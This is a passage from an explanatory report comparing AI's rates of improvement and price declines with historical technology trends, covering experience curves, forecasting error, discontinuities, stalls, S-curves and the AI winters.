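In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Their data covered 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, with 10 to 39 years of costs and production for each.

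Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual production, which captures economies of scale but not accumulated experience, made worse short-term forecasts. A formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount.

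Forecasts of technology costs become less accurate over longer periods. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond worked out why. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk, in which the logarithm of the cost falls by k in an average year but also receives a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a technology that has had a bad year doesn't return to its old trend line. If the shocks are independent, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

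error = K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root is the accumulation of shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it is larger when the record is short.

For solar panels, k is 0.10, K is 0.15 and m is 33. The central forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of the starting price, and the formula gives an error of 0.54. The true error is larger because good years tend to cluster together, as do bad years. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises it to 0.73, which gives about a two-in-three chance that the price ends up between 18% and 76% of where it started. That range may be narrow enough for planning a power grid, but it is too wide for pricing a contract.

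In a test of more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, the method's errors grew about as the theory predicts. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this. Expert judgement can be much worse. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

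Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improve fastest are the hardest to forecast. DNA sequencing is the extreme case, with an average yearly improvement (k) of 0.84 and a standard deviation (K) of 0.83, both in natural-log units. Its cost would barely change in a year one standard deviation worse than average, but would fall more than fivefold in a year one standard deviation better.

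### Yearly rates of improvement

Most of the rates below come from Farmer and Lafond's data, but four other studies fill gaps. William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people did sums by hand. Ziegler and Trancik (2021) found that lithium-ion battery cells became 13% cheaper per unit of stored energy each year from 1992 to 2016. Fouquet and Pearson (2006) found that light in Britain in 2000 cost less than 1/3,000 of what it did in 1800. The International Council on Clean Transportation (2020) reported that new airliners burned 41% less fuel in 2019 than in 1970.

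| Technology | Amount per dollar, yearly factor | Time for the cost to halve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 2.32 | 10 months | Farmer and Lafond |
| Hard disks | 1.79 | 14 months | Farmer and Lafond |
| Transistors | 1.65 | 17 months | Farmer and Lafond |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 1.57 | 18 months | Farmer and Lafond |
| AI chips since 2023 | 1.49 | 21 months | Epoch AI |
| Laser diodes | 1.43 | 23 months | Farmer and Lafond |
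| Computing, over about 150 years | 1.21 to 1.24 | 3 to 4 years | Nordhaus |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1.15 | 5 years | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Solar panels | 1.11 | 7 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Lighting in Britain, 1800–2000 | 1.04 | 17 years | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Wind turbines in Denmark | 1.04 | 17 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| New airliners (fuel, not dollars) | 1.01 | over 60 years | International Council on Clean Transportation |

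Nordhaus found a major break in the trend for computing around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones and progress became much faster. The average for computing therefore combines very different rates of progress, and a steady exponential that fits a few decades well may be wrong over a century.

Most technologies improve far more slowly than computers. The median k among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies is 0.07, a fall in cost of about 7% a year. Only five exceed 0.12: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory and laser diodes. This median somewhat overstates typical progress, because Farmer and Lafond had already excluded 13 products whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including petrol, sugar and nuclear electricity. The real price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond also used whatever data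 were available, and more than half of the 53 technologies are chemicals, so the median describes this collection better than it describes technology in general.

Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of American patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated each technology's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the network of patent citations. The estimates rely on a statistical link between centrality and improvement that researchers found in about 30 technologies with measured rates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that in an earlier version of the method, information from patents accounted for 76% of the variation in the rates of 28 technologies.

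The estimates range from 1.9% a year, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for software that manages client-server networks. These percentages are values of k, so the fastest technology would improve by a factor of e^2.288, or nearly ten, each year. Most of the fastest-improving technologies are software. The estimates at the top of the range are predictions from patents, and there is little data to check them against because hardly anyone has measured software performance directly over long periods.

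### Gains in classical algorithms

AI's efficiency gains most closely resemble improvements in ordinary algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to sort lists, plan routes or factor numbers. A better algorithm gets the same answer with fewer operations.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, in areas that included chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, and scheduling and other optimization problems. If hardware improves by 50% a year, algorithms would add about 22 to 50% a year. The improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over years.

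Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied a wider sample of 113 families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43% of the families had brought users gains at least as large as those from better hardware.

A better algorithm often gives a larger speedup on larger problems because the number of steps it takes grows more slowly. Sorting n items takes about n² steps with a simple method and about n × log₂ n with a good one.

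| Items to sort | Simple method, steps | Better method, steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |

The same invention gives 500 times as much benefit on the longer list. The Transformer's advantage over older networks also grew with scale.

By this standard, AI's efficiency gains are fast. A threefold yearly gain, at the low end of most published estimates, is more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as the top of Grace's range. But the two kinds of gain aren't quite comparable, because a faster sorting algorithm has to return the same list, while the AI estimates also include gains from better training data and from models learning from the outputs of stronger ones. Steven Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction,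 have improved efficiency by about 30% a year, which is well within Grace's range. AI's algorithms may therefore be improving at a fairly ordinary rate, with better data and training methods accounting for the rest of the gain.

### The falling price of AI

AI companies charge for their models by the token, and Epoch AI used these prices to track the cost of reaching a given score on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million. The price had fallen about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend line for all the record-low prices is steeper, at 40-fold a year.

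The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score level. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, which ended in early 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue. The GPQA example also overstates the progress a little. GPT-4's score of 33% was not hard to match cheaply, since guessing on the test's four-choice questions would score 25%.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. They multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens that it used, and fitted

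ln(cost) = a + b × (log-odds of a correct answer) + c × time.

The coefficient c measures how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. From April 2024 to November 2025, the lowest cost of a given score on science and mathematics questions fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimate for software tasks is similar but much less certain. The decline was slower by almost a factor of two when the data included models that older ones had already beaten on both price and score. Costs fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

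Not all of that is technical progress, because competition also cuts prices. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models whose weights are public. Anyone can run such a model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After dividing out hardware improvements, they found a remaining gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for GPQA as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. As an illustration, a sevenfold fall in price might be the product of a factor of 3 from algorithms, 1.5 from cheaper chips and about 1.6 from shrinking profit margins.

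A much slower decline appears in Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, which measures prices more as a statistics office would. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and gave each model a capability score based on many benchmarks. He then fitted

ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect.

The month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability across the whole market, not just the cheapest offerings. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), so a dollar bought 1.7 times as much each year.

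Nearly all of this decline came from companies releasing better models at similar prices. The price of a model already on the market fell by only 7% a year. Half of the total decline came in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the nine older benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models might have been trained on the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the decline to between 29% and 32% a year, depending on the statistical method. The same methods gave 40% to 59% with all the benchmarks. Some of the apparent fall in the price of AI therefore probably comes from models getting better at familiar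 tests.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The paper calls both rates faster than Moore's law, which is true if the law means a doubling of transistor counts every two years. But transistor prices halved every 1.4 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, so token prices for mid-tier models have fallen slightly more slowly than transistor prices did.

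| What the study follows | Period | Amount per dollar, yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price per token for a fixed score (Epoch AI) | to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Lowest cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Price per token, economy models (Du) | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 |
| Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
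| Price per token, mid-tier models (Du) | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 |
| Price per token of the same models (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

### Why the prices disagree

Gundlach and colleagues think one of the main reasons their figures are lower than Epoch AI's is that newer models write more tokens. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so the answer costs 1 cent. A newer reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but writes 20,000 tokens before it answers, so the answer costs 4 cents. The price of an answer has quadrupled even though the price per token has fallen by 80%. If the older model could have answered the question just as well, the user is worse off. Gundlach and colleagues also had far more models per benchmark, and their data began later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period.

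But the cost per task doesn't always fall more slowly than the price per token. Zhu reports that *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman (2026), found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The study used the cheapest of all combinations of model, reasoning setting and token limit. Zhu also tried to measure the cost of completed tasks himself, but he couldn't establish that it had fallen, because he had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to all the earlier months. His data covered just 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest, so the two results don't contradict each other.

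The larger gap is between the fall in the lowest price and the fall in the average price across the market. If ten equally capable models all cost $10 and one drops to $1, the lowest price falls tenfold, but the geometric average, which studies that work with logarithms use, falls by only 21%. The lowest price matters more to customers who are free to switch, and customers do seem to switch. Among 56 models with usage data for 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold a year when every model counted equally and 22-fold when models were weighted by use. That subset comes from a single marketplace, whose customers may be unusually keen to find bargains.

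Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, who worked on Epoch AI's price study, says that any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but reasoning models keep improving as users spend more on running them. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get its o3 model's best results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

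Part of AI's progress comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA constant, scores improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant slowed improvement much less in competition mathematics and software, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved the models there without making them so much more expensive to run.

### Whether AI's rates are outside the usual range

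AI has improved much faster than the typical technology on all of these measures except the prices of models already on sale. Whether it has improved faster than every other technology depends on which AI figure one compares with which record.

Farmer and Lafond mostly used typical prices across an industry, so Zhu's index is the better match for their data. Its yearly factor of 1.7 is almost the same as the 1.65 for transistors and well below the 2.32 for DNA sequencing. Singh and colleagues count only record-setting products, leaving out any that an earlier one had beaten. Gundlach and colleagues selected models in nearly the same way, and their factor of 5 to 10 doesn't exceed the nearly tenfold rate that Singh and colleagues predict for the fastest software. When the measures are comparable, AI is among the fastest-improving technologies on record but not clearly improving faster than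 all the others.

The choice of comparison class matters just as much. AI is software that runs on chips, so it benefits from better chips as well as from improvements of its own. The natural comparison is with computing and software, which have improved quickly for decades, and AI stands out less against them than against chemicals and wind turbines. There is also a selection effect, since people ask whether AI is exceptional because it has recently been fast. A fair comparison would use the fastest few years of other technologies rather than their long-run averages.

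Nearly all the available data on AI prices come from those few years. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover 19 months and Zhu's cover 18, compared with 38 years for transistors. Such short records prove little. For example, with an average rate of 0.84 and independent yearly shocks of 0.83, the cost of DNA sequencing would fall fivefold a year or faster in about one 19-month period in eight. A very fast-improving technology could therefore match the lower end of Gundlach's range over 19 months by luck, though luck would be a much less likely explanation for a tenfold yearly fall.

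A short record also makes forecasts less accurate. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a five-year forecast based on two years of data has about 1.7 times the error of one based on 33 years. Even that figure assumes we know the typical size of the shocks, which we can't estimate from two years of data. The seven flat months in Zhu's index might be the start of a slowdown or an ordinary gap between releases.

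The record for training costs is longer, and AI looks more exceptional on it. If compute efficiency triples each year and chips provide 49% more computing power per dollar, the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.8 times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. This is probably the best evidence that AI is improving faster than any other measured technology, but it depends on very uncertain estimates of compute efficiency.

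### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should expect AI to change the world at about the speed of earlier inventions. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can remain in control of, and that its effects on the economy will probably unfold over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

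Narayanan and Kapoor's main point is that progress in AI methods is different from progress in AI's use. Researchers first develop a method, such as a better language model. Companies then have to build products that are reliable enough for a particular job. After that, people have to learn to use the products, and organizations have to change how they work, which is often the slowest part. For example, factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, once owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because of regulation and the need for testing.

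AI's measured rates of improvement look much faster than normal. Lighting in Britain took two centuries to become 3,000 times cheaper, as people went from candles and oil lamps to gas and then electricity. If the cost of a given AI capability falls 5-fold or 10-fold a year, it would fall about that much in five years or less.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI methods are improving at an ordinary pace, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Benchmark scores and prices mostly measure methods, so they can change very fast while hospitals and law firms change slowly. Cheaper AI does make adoption easier, and AI agents may eventually do some of the work of fitting it into an organization. But a price drop from ten cents to one cent won't make a hospital adopt a system sooner if the hospital is waiting for evidence that the system is safe.

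The argument about slow adoption is weaker for AI research itself. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish training it, their staff are keen to do so, and mistakes in an experiment usually do little harm. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy could limit the revenue that pays for further research, but it does little to stop AI from speeding up work on the next model.

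## Sudden jumps and long stalls in other technologies

Average yearly rates, such as those for transistors and solar panels, can hide sudden jumps and long periods without progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

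### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years. Its researchers fit a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier records and work out how long the old rate would have taken to produce the new advance. Then they subtract the time that actually passed:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly gain − years since the old record.

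Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now raises it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at the old rate. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms of the records.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

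Superconductors give a clean example. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the record at 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986, after decades in which it had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper reached 93 kelvin:

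(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years.

Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. With the new ceramics, the record temperature began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times as fast as before.

### Explosives and Atlantic crossings

Nuclear weapons caused a much bigger jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear bombs, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. The earlier progress was two doublings in a thousand years. At that pace, the next 11 or so doublings, from 2 to 4,500, would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years from its fuller data, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.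 *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT.

The first nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. An early bomb cost roughly $16,800 to produce per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Including research and factories, the figure for the bombs built by 1946 is $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones.

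The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts this at 351 years of progress at the previous rate. But aircraft had been improving step by step since 1903, when the Wright brothers' plane could already fly about as fast as the best liner of 1909, though not far. A plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic non-stop, and by the time planes had that range, they were far faster than ships.

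Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile greatly shortened the time needed to deliver a bomb across the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go very fast to get that far. Anyone following rocket speeds could therefore have seen that the first one with enough range would break the record by a wide margin.

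The size of a jump also depends on the measure used. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, put the speed of sending short messages across the Atlantic 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts found jumps in about half of its trends.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
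|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The 14 large, robust jumps came from only ten events, because one event can affect several trends. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new records but, on average, 14% of a trend's total progress.

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. It chose trends that it suspected of containing jumps, so it calls its figures a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in technology in general.

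*A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less biased sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It judged that 12 of them plausibly had a big jump and guessed that a third of those, or 4 of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. Seven of the 12 were also in AI Impacts' study, which had confirmed three of them. Applying that proportion to all 12 gives about 5 of the 50, or 10%. The sample is small and the judgements are one person's, but 10% is a better starting point than 32%.

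AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade for a given trend. The chance is probably higher for a modern technology, because the average includes thousands of years in antiquity and most of the jumps came after 1800.

Progress sometimes speeds up starting with a jump, as it did with superconductors. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

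But a jump can also come just before a stall. Five Egyptian pyramids raised the record height for a building from 13 to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then no one built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Demand for a ship that size was too low, and by many measures no one built a larger one for 40 years.

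### Whether recent AI models were jumps

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the two areas of AI it studied. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and that trend covered a very short period.

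This is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth, because a ten-year jump is almost impossible in a field that moves this fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises 14 points a year, so a model would have to be 140 points above the trend, which corresponds to about 28 doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of 270 million. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, even a sudden 10,000-fold increase would be a jump of only 5.7 years. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* similarly argued that a secret trillion-dollar AI project would have put its builders just under four years ahead of the trend at the time.

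Commenters there also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had ten times as many weights as the largest language model of a few months earlier, so it was arguably a jump in size. But OpenAI had spent more on training it, and its ability to predict text was about what the already known scaling laws implied for that much compute.

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 was about a much smaller jump. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model appeared to show six months of progress in two months, which would be a four-month jump by AI Impacts' method. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch's scale were about 161, which was on trend, and Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. His best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at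 the top end.

A reader replied that the estimate of 161 was just Anthropic's own figure converted to Epoch's scale. If so, the model looked like a jump only when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, which would fit Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.

One early result also isn't enough to distinguish a jump from an acceleration. Suppose the normal rate is 14 points a year. A one-off jump equal to four months' progress puts a developer 4.7 points above the old trend, and it stays that far above. A developer whose rate has doubled is also 4.7 points above the old trend after four months, but 14 points above after a year. Anthropic's later, unreleased models kept moving further above its old trend, which is why thezvi rejects a single step at Mythos. That seems right for Anthropic, though Mythos was on trend for the field as a whole.

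An AI model can fit the existing trend and still change things suddenly for the people it affects. One commenter asks whether the gradual growth of European ships would have seemed continuous to the Aztecs. AI agents may also have thresholds, as early aircraft did with range. An agent that finds most of the steps in a cyberattack but can't connect them is of little use to an attacker, but a small improvement could make it dangerous.

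### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The Boeing 707 of the 1960s had a cruising speed of 525 knots. By 2009, airliners cruised at 480 to 510 knots, according to MIT's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. In it, aeronautics professor Mark Drela explains that the main reason is fuel. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster takes 21% more energy (1.1² = 1.21), as Slate points out. Modern engines with large front fans also work best at somewhat lower speeds.

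Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it carried a passenger only 16 miles on a gallon of fuel, compared with 54 for the DC-10, an ordinary airliner of the time. Acoustics Today (2015) reports that only 14 Concordes entered commercial service. Many countries also restricted where supersonic planes could operate by banning supersonic flight over land because of the loud boom it produces on the ground. The United States imposed its ban in 1973 and did not propose replacing it with a noise limit until July 2026, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

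So the physics of flight made higher speeds expensive, and too few passengers were willing to pay for them. The bans closed many routes, but a plane that burned more than three times as much fuel per passenger would probably have struggled even without them. Aircraft makers worked on improving fuel economy instead.

### Why nuclear power became more expensive

Nuclear plants in America became much more expensive to build. Those begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to IFP, an American think tank. The Belfer Center contrasts this with solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which became cheaper. If experience always lowered costs, as Wright's law implies, nuclear plants should have become cheaper too.

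Safety rules explain part of the increase. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke writes that the best-documented cause is the practice of applying new requirements to plants already under construction. The typical reactor that was under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards cost 2.8 times as much as those completed before the accident and took 2.2 times as long to build. But costs had started to rise much earlier. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* reports that they rose 15–20% between March 1967 and March 1968, partly because labour and materials had become more expensive for every kind of power plant.

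The Three Mile Island figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in several countries. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) criticizes the paper for choosing data selectively and leaving out interest on loans. Interest nearly doubled the cost of the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. Including interest would probably make the Three Mile Island comparison look worse, since the later plants took longer to build.

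Costs did not rise everywhere, and Pielke concludes that the increase came from particular institutions and policies. Regulation, delays and the cost of construction caused this stall, not physics, since a reactor works as well as it did in 1970.

### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. Commercial processors went from 1 gigahertz (a billion steps a second) in 2000 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, but in 2024 the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 gigahertz. Heat was the main obstacle. The power that a transistor uses to switch is proportional to

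capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of chips shrank transistors by about 30% in each direction. That reduced their capacitance to 0.7 of its old value and let engineers lower the voltage by the same proportion and run the clock 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then used 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or 0.48, of the old power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre stayed about the same.

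Engineers then found they could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, each transistor uses almost as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98), and the heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation. Chip makers raised clock speeds more slowly and put several processors on each chip instead.

Physical limits and the cost of cooling stopped the rise in clock speeds. This did little harm to AI, because training a neural network involves huge numbers of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. GPUs, which have thousands of small processing units, kept improving afterwards.

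### S-curves

Many technologies follow an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then fast progress, and then a levelling off near some limit. The standard formula is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the limit, k sets the speed and t₀ is the time at which the technology is halfway to the limit. The proportional growth rate at any moment is k × (1 − y/L). A technology at 1% of its limit grows at 99% of its initial speed, and one at 10% still grows at 90% of it.

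This makes the bend hard to see in advance. The table compares three technologies that start at 1 and initially double about once a year.

| Year | No limit | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years, the technologies with limits of 100 and 1,000 differ by 6%, which is well within the error of most measurements. After ten years, the one with the higher limit is more than five times as good as the other. By the time the difference is obvious, the one with the lower limit is already slowing down.

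A series of S-curves can look like one exponential. Suppose each new technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off, and a successor arrives every ten years. Over 50 years, performance rises 100,000-fold, and its curve on a logarithmic chart looks nearly straight. The curve stays that way only if someone keeps inventing successors in time. Atlantic crossings went from steamships to propeller planes to jets, but no faster airliner followed Concorde.

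AI's record probably also combines several S-curves. Transformers took over from LSTMs, and reinforcement learning for reasoning began to contribute heavily in late 2024. OpenAI's measure of pretraining stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but post-training and reasoning kept its models improving, and pretraining picked up again in 2026. Looking only at pretraining in 2025 could therefore have given the false impression that AI had stalled.

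This makes predictions of an imminent plateau unreliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. The gains from reinforcement learning may level off too, and no one knows whether another method will be ready if they do.

### The AI winters

AI has had two long slumps in funding and confidence, which researchers call AI winters. In the 1960s, some leading researchers predicted that machines would match people within a generation. Their programs worked on small puzzles but failed on realistic problems, because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. A program with 10 choices at each step has 100,000 sequences to consider after 5 steps and 10²⁰ after 20. James Lighthill criticised AI research for this failure in a 1973 report for the British government, which then cut support for most university AI research. The American defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding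 in the mid-1970s.

Expert systems ended that winter around 1980. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the components for computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation, and people at the time estimated that it saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982, Japan began a large AI project called the Fifth Generation, and Britain and the United States responded with programmes of their own.

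The second winter began in the late 1980s. Expert systems became expensive to maintain as their rules multiplied, and they failed badly on cases the rules did not cover. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. DARPA cut funding again, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

This winter ended gradually. During the 1990s, researchers turned from hand-written rules to statistical methods that learn from data, while computers became cheaper and the internet supplied more data. Neural networks were part of this shift but remained unfashionable until AlexNet's success in 2012.

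Computers improved throughout both AI winters, so the winters were mainly failures of method and demand. Progress also continued in some areas. AI Impacts' chess ratings cover the whole second winter and show no large break, because chess programs could use faster computers regardless of what investors thought of expert systems.

A new AI winter would probably also start with a loss of funding. Today's developers have much larger revenues than the expert-system companies had, and their methods have worked on a far wider range of problems. But they need far more investment to keep going, and training compute grows mostly because spending does. If customers or lenders lost confidence, training compute would stop growing fivefold a year even if the methods still worked.

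No count of stalls is as careful as AI Impacts' count of jumps, so it's hard to estimate the probability of a stall. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their original 66 products, about a fifth, for lack of improvement, which gives a rough idea of how often costs fail to fall at all. AI is plainly not in that group, but neither were airliners in 1960 or processors in 2000, before their speeds levelled off. Large jumps are uncommon but do happen, and a trend that has lasted for decades can end within a few years. AI's index has followed its present, faster trend only since 2024. Extrapolating that trend one more year is reasonable, but extrapolating it ten years requires a good reason to think that new methods and money will keep arriving.

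## Whether self-improvement compounds or runs into diminishing returns

AI systems now help build their successors, which is one reason to expect progress to continue or speed up. But other technologies have helped build their successors for centuries without improving explosively.

### Technologies that helped to build themselves

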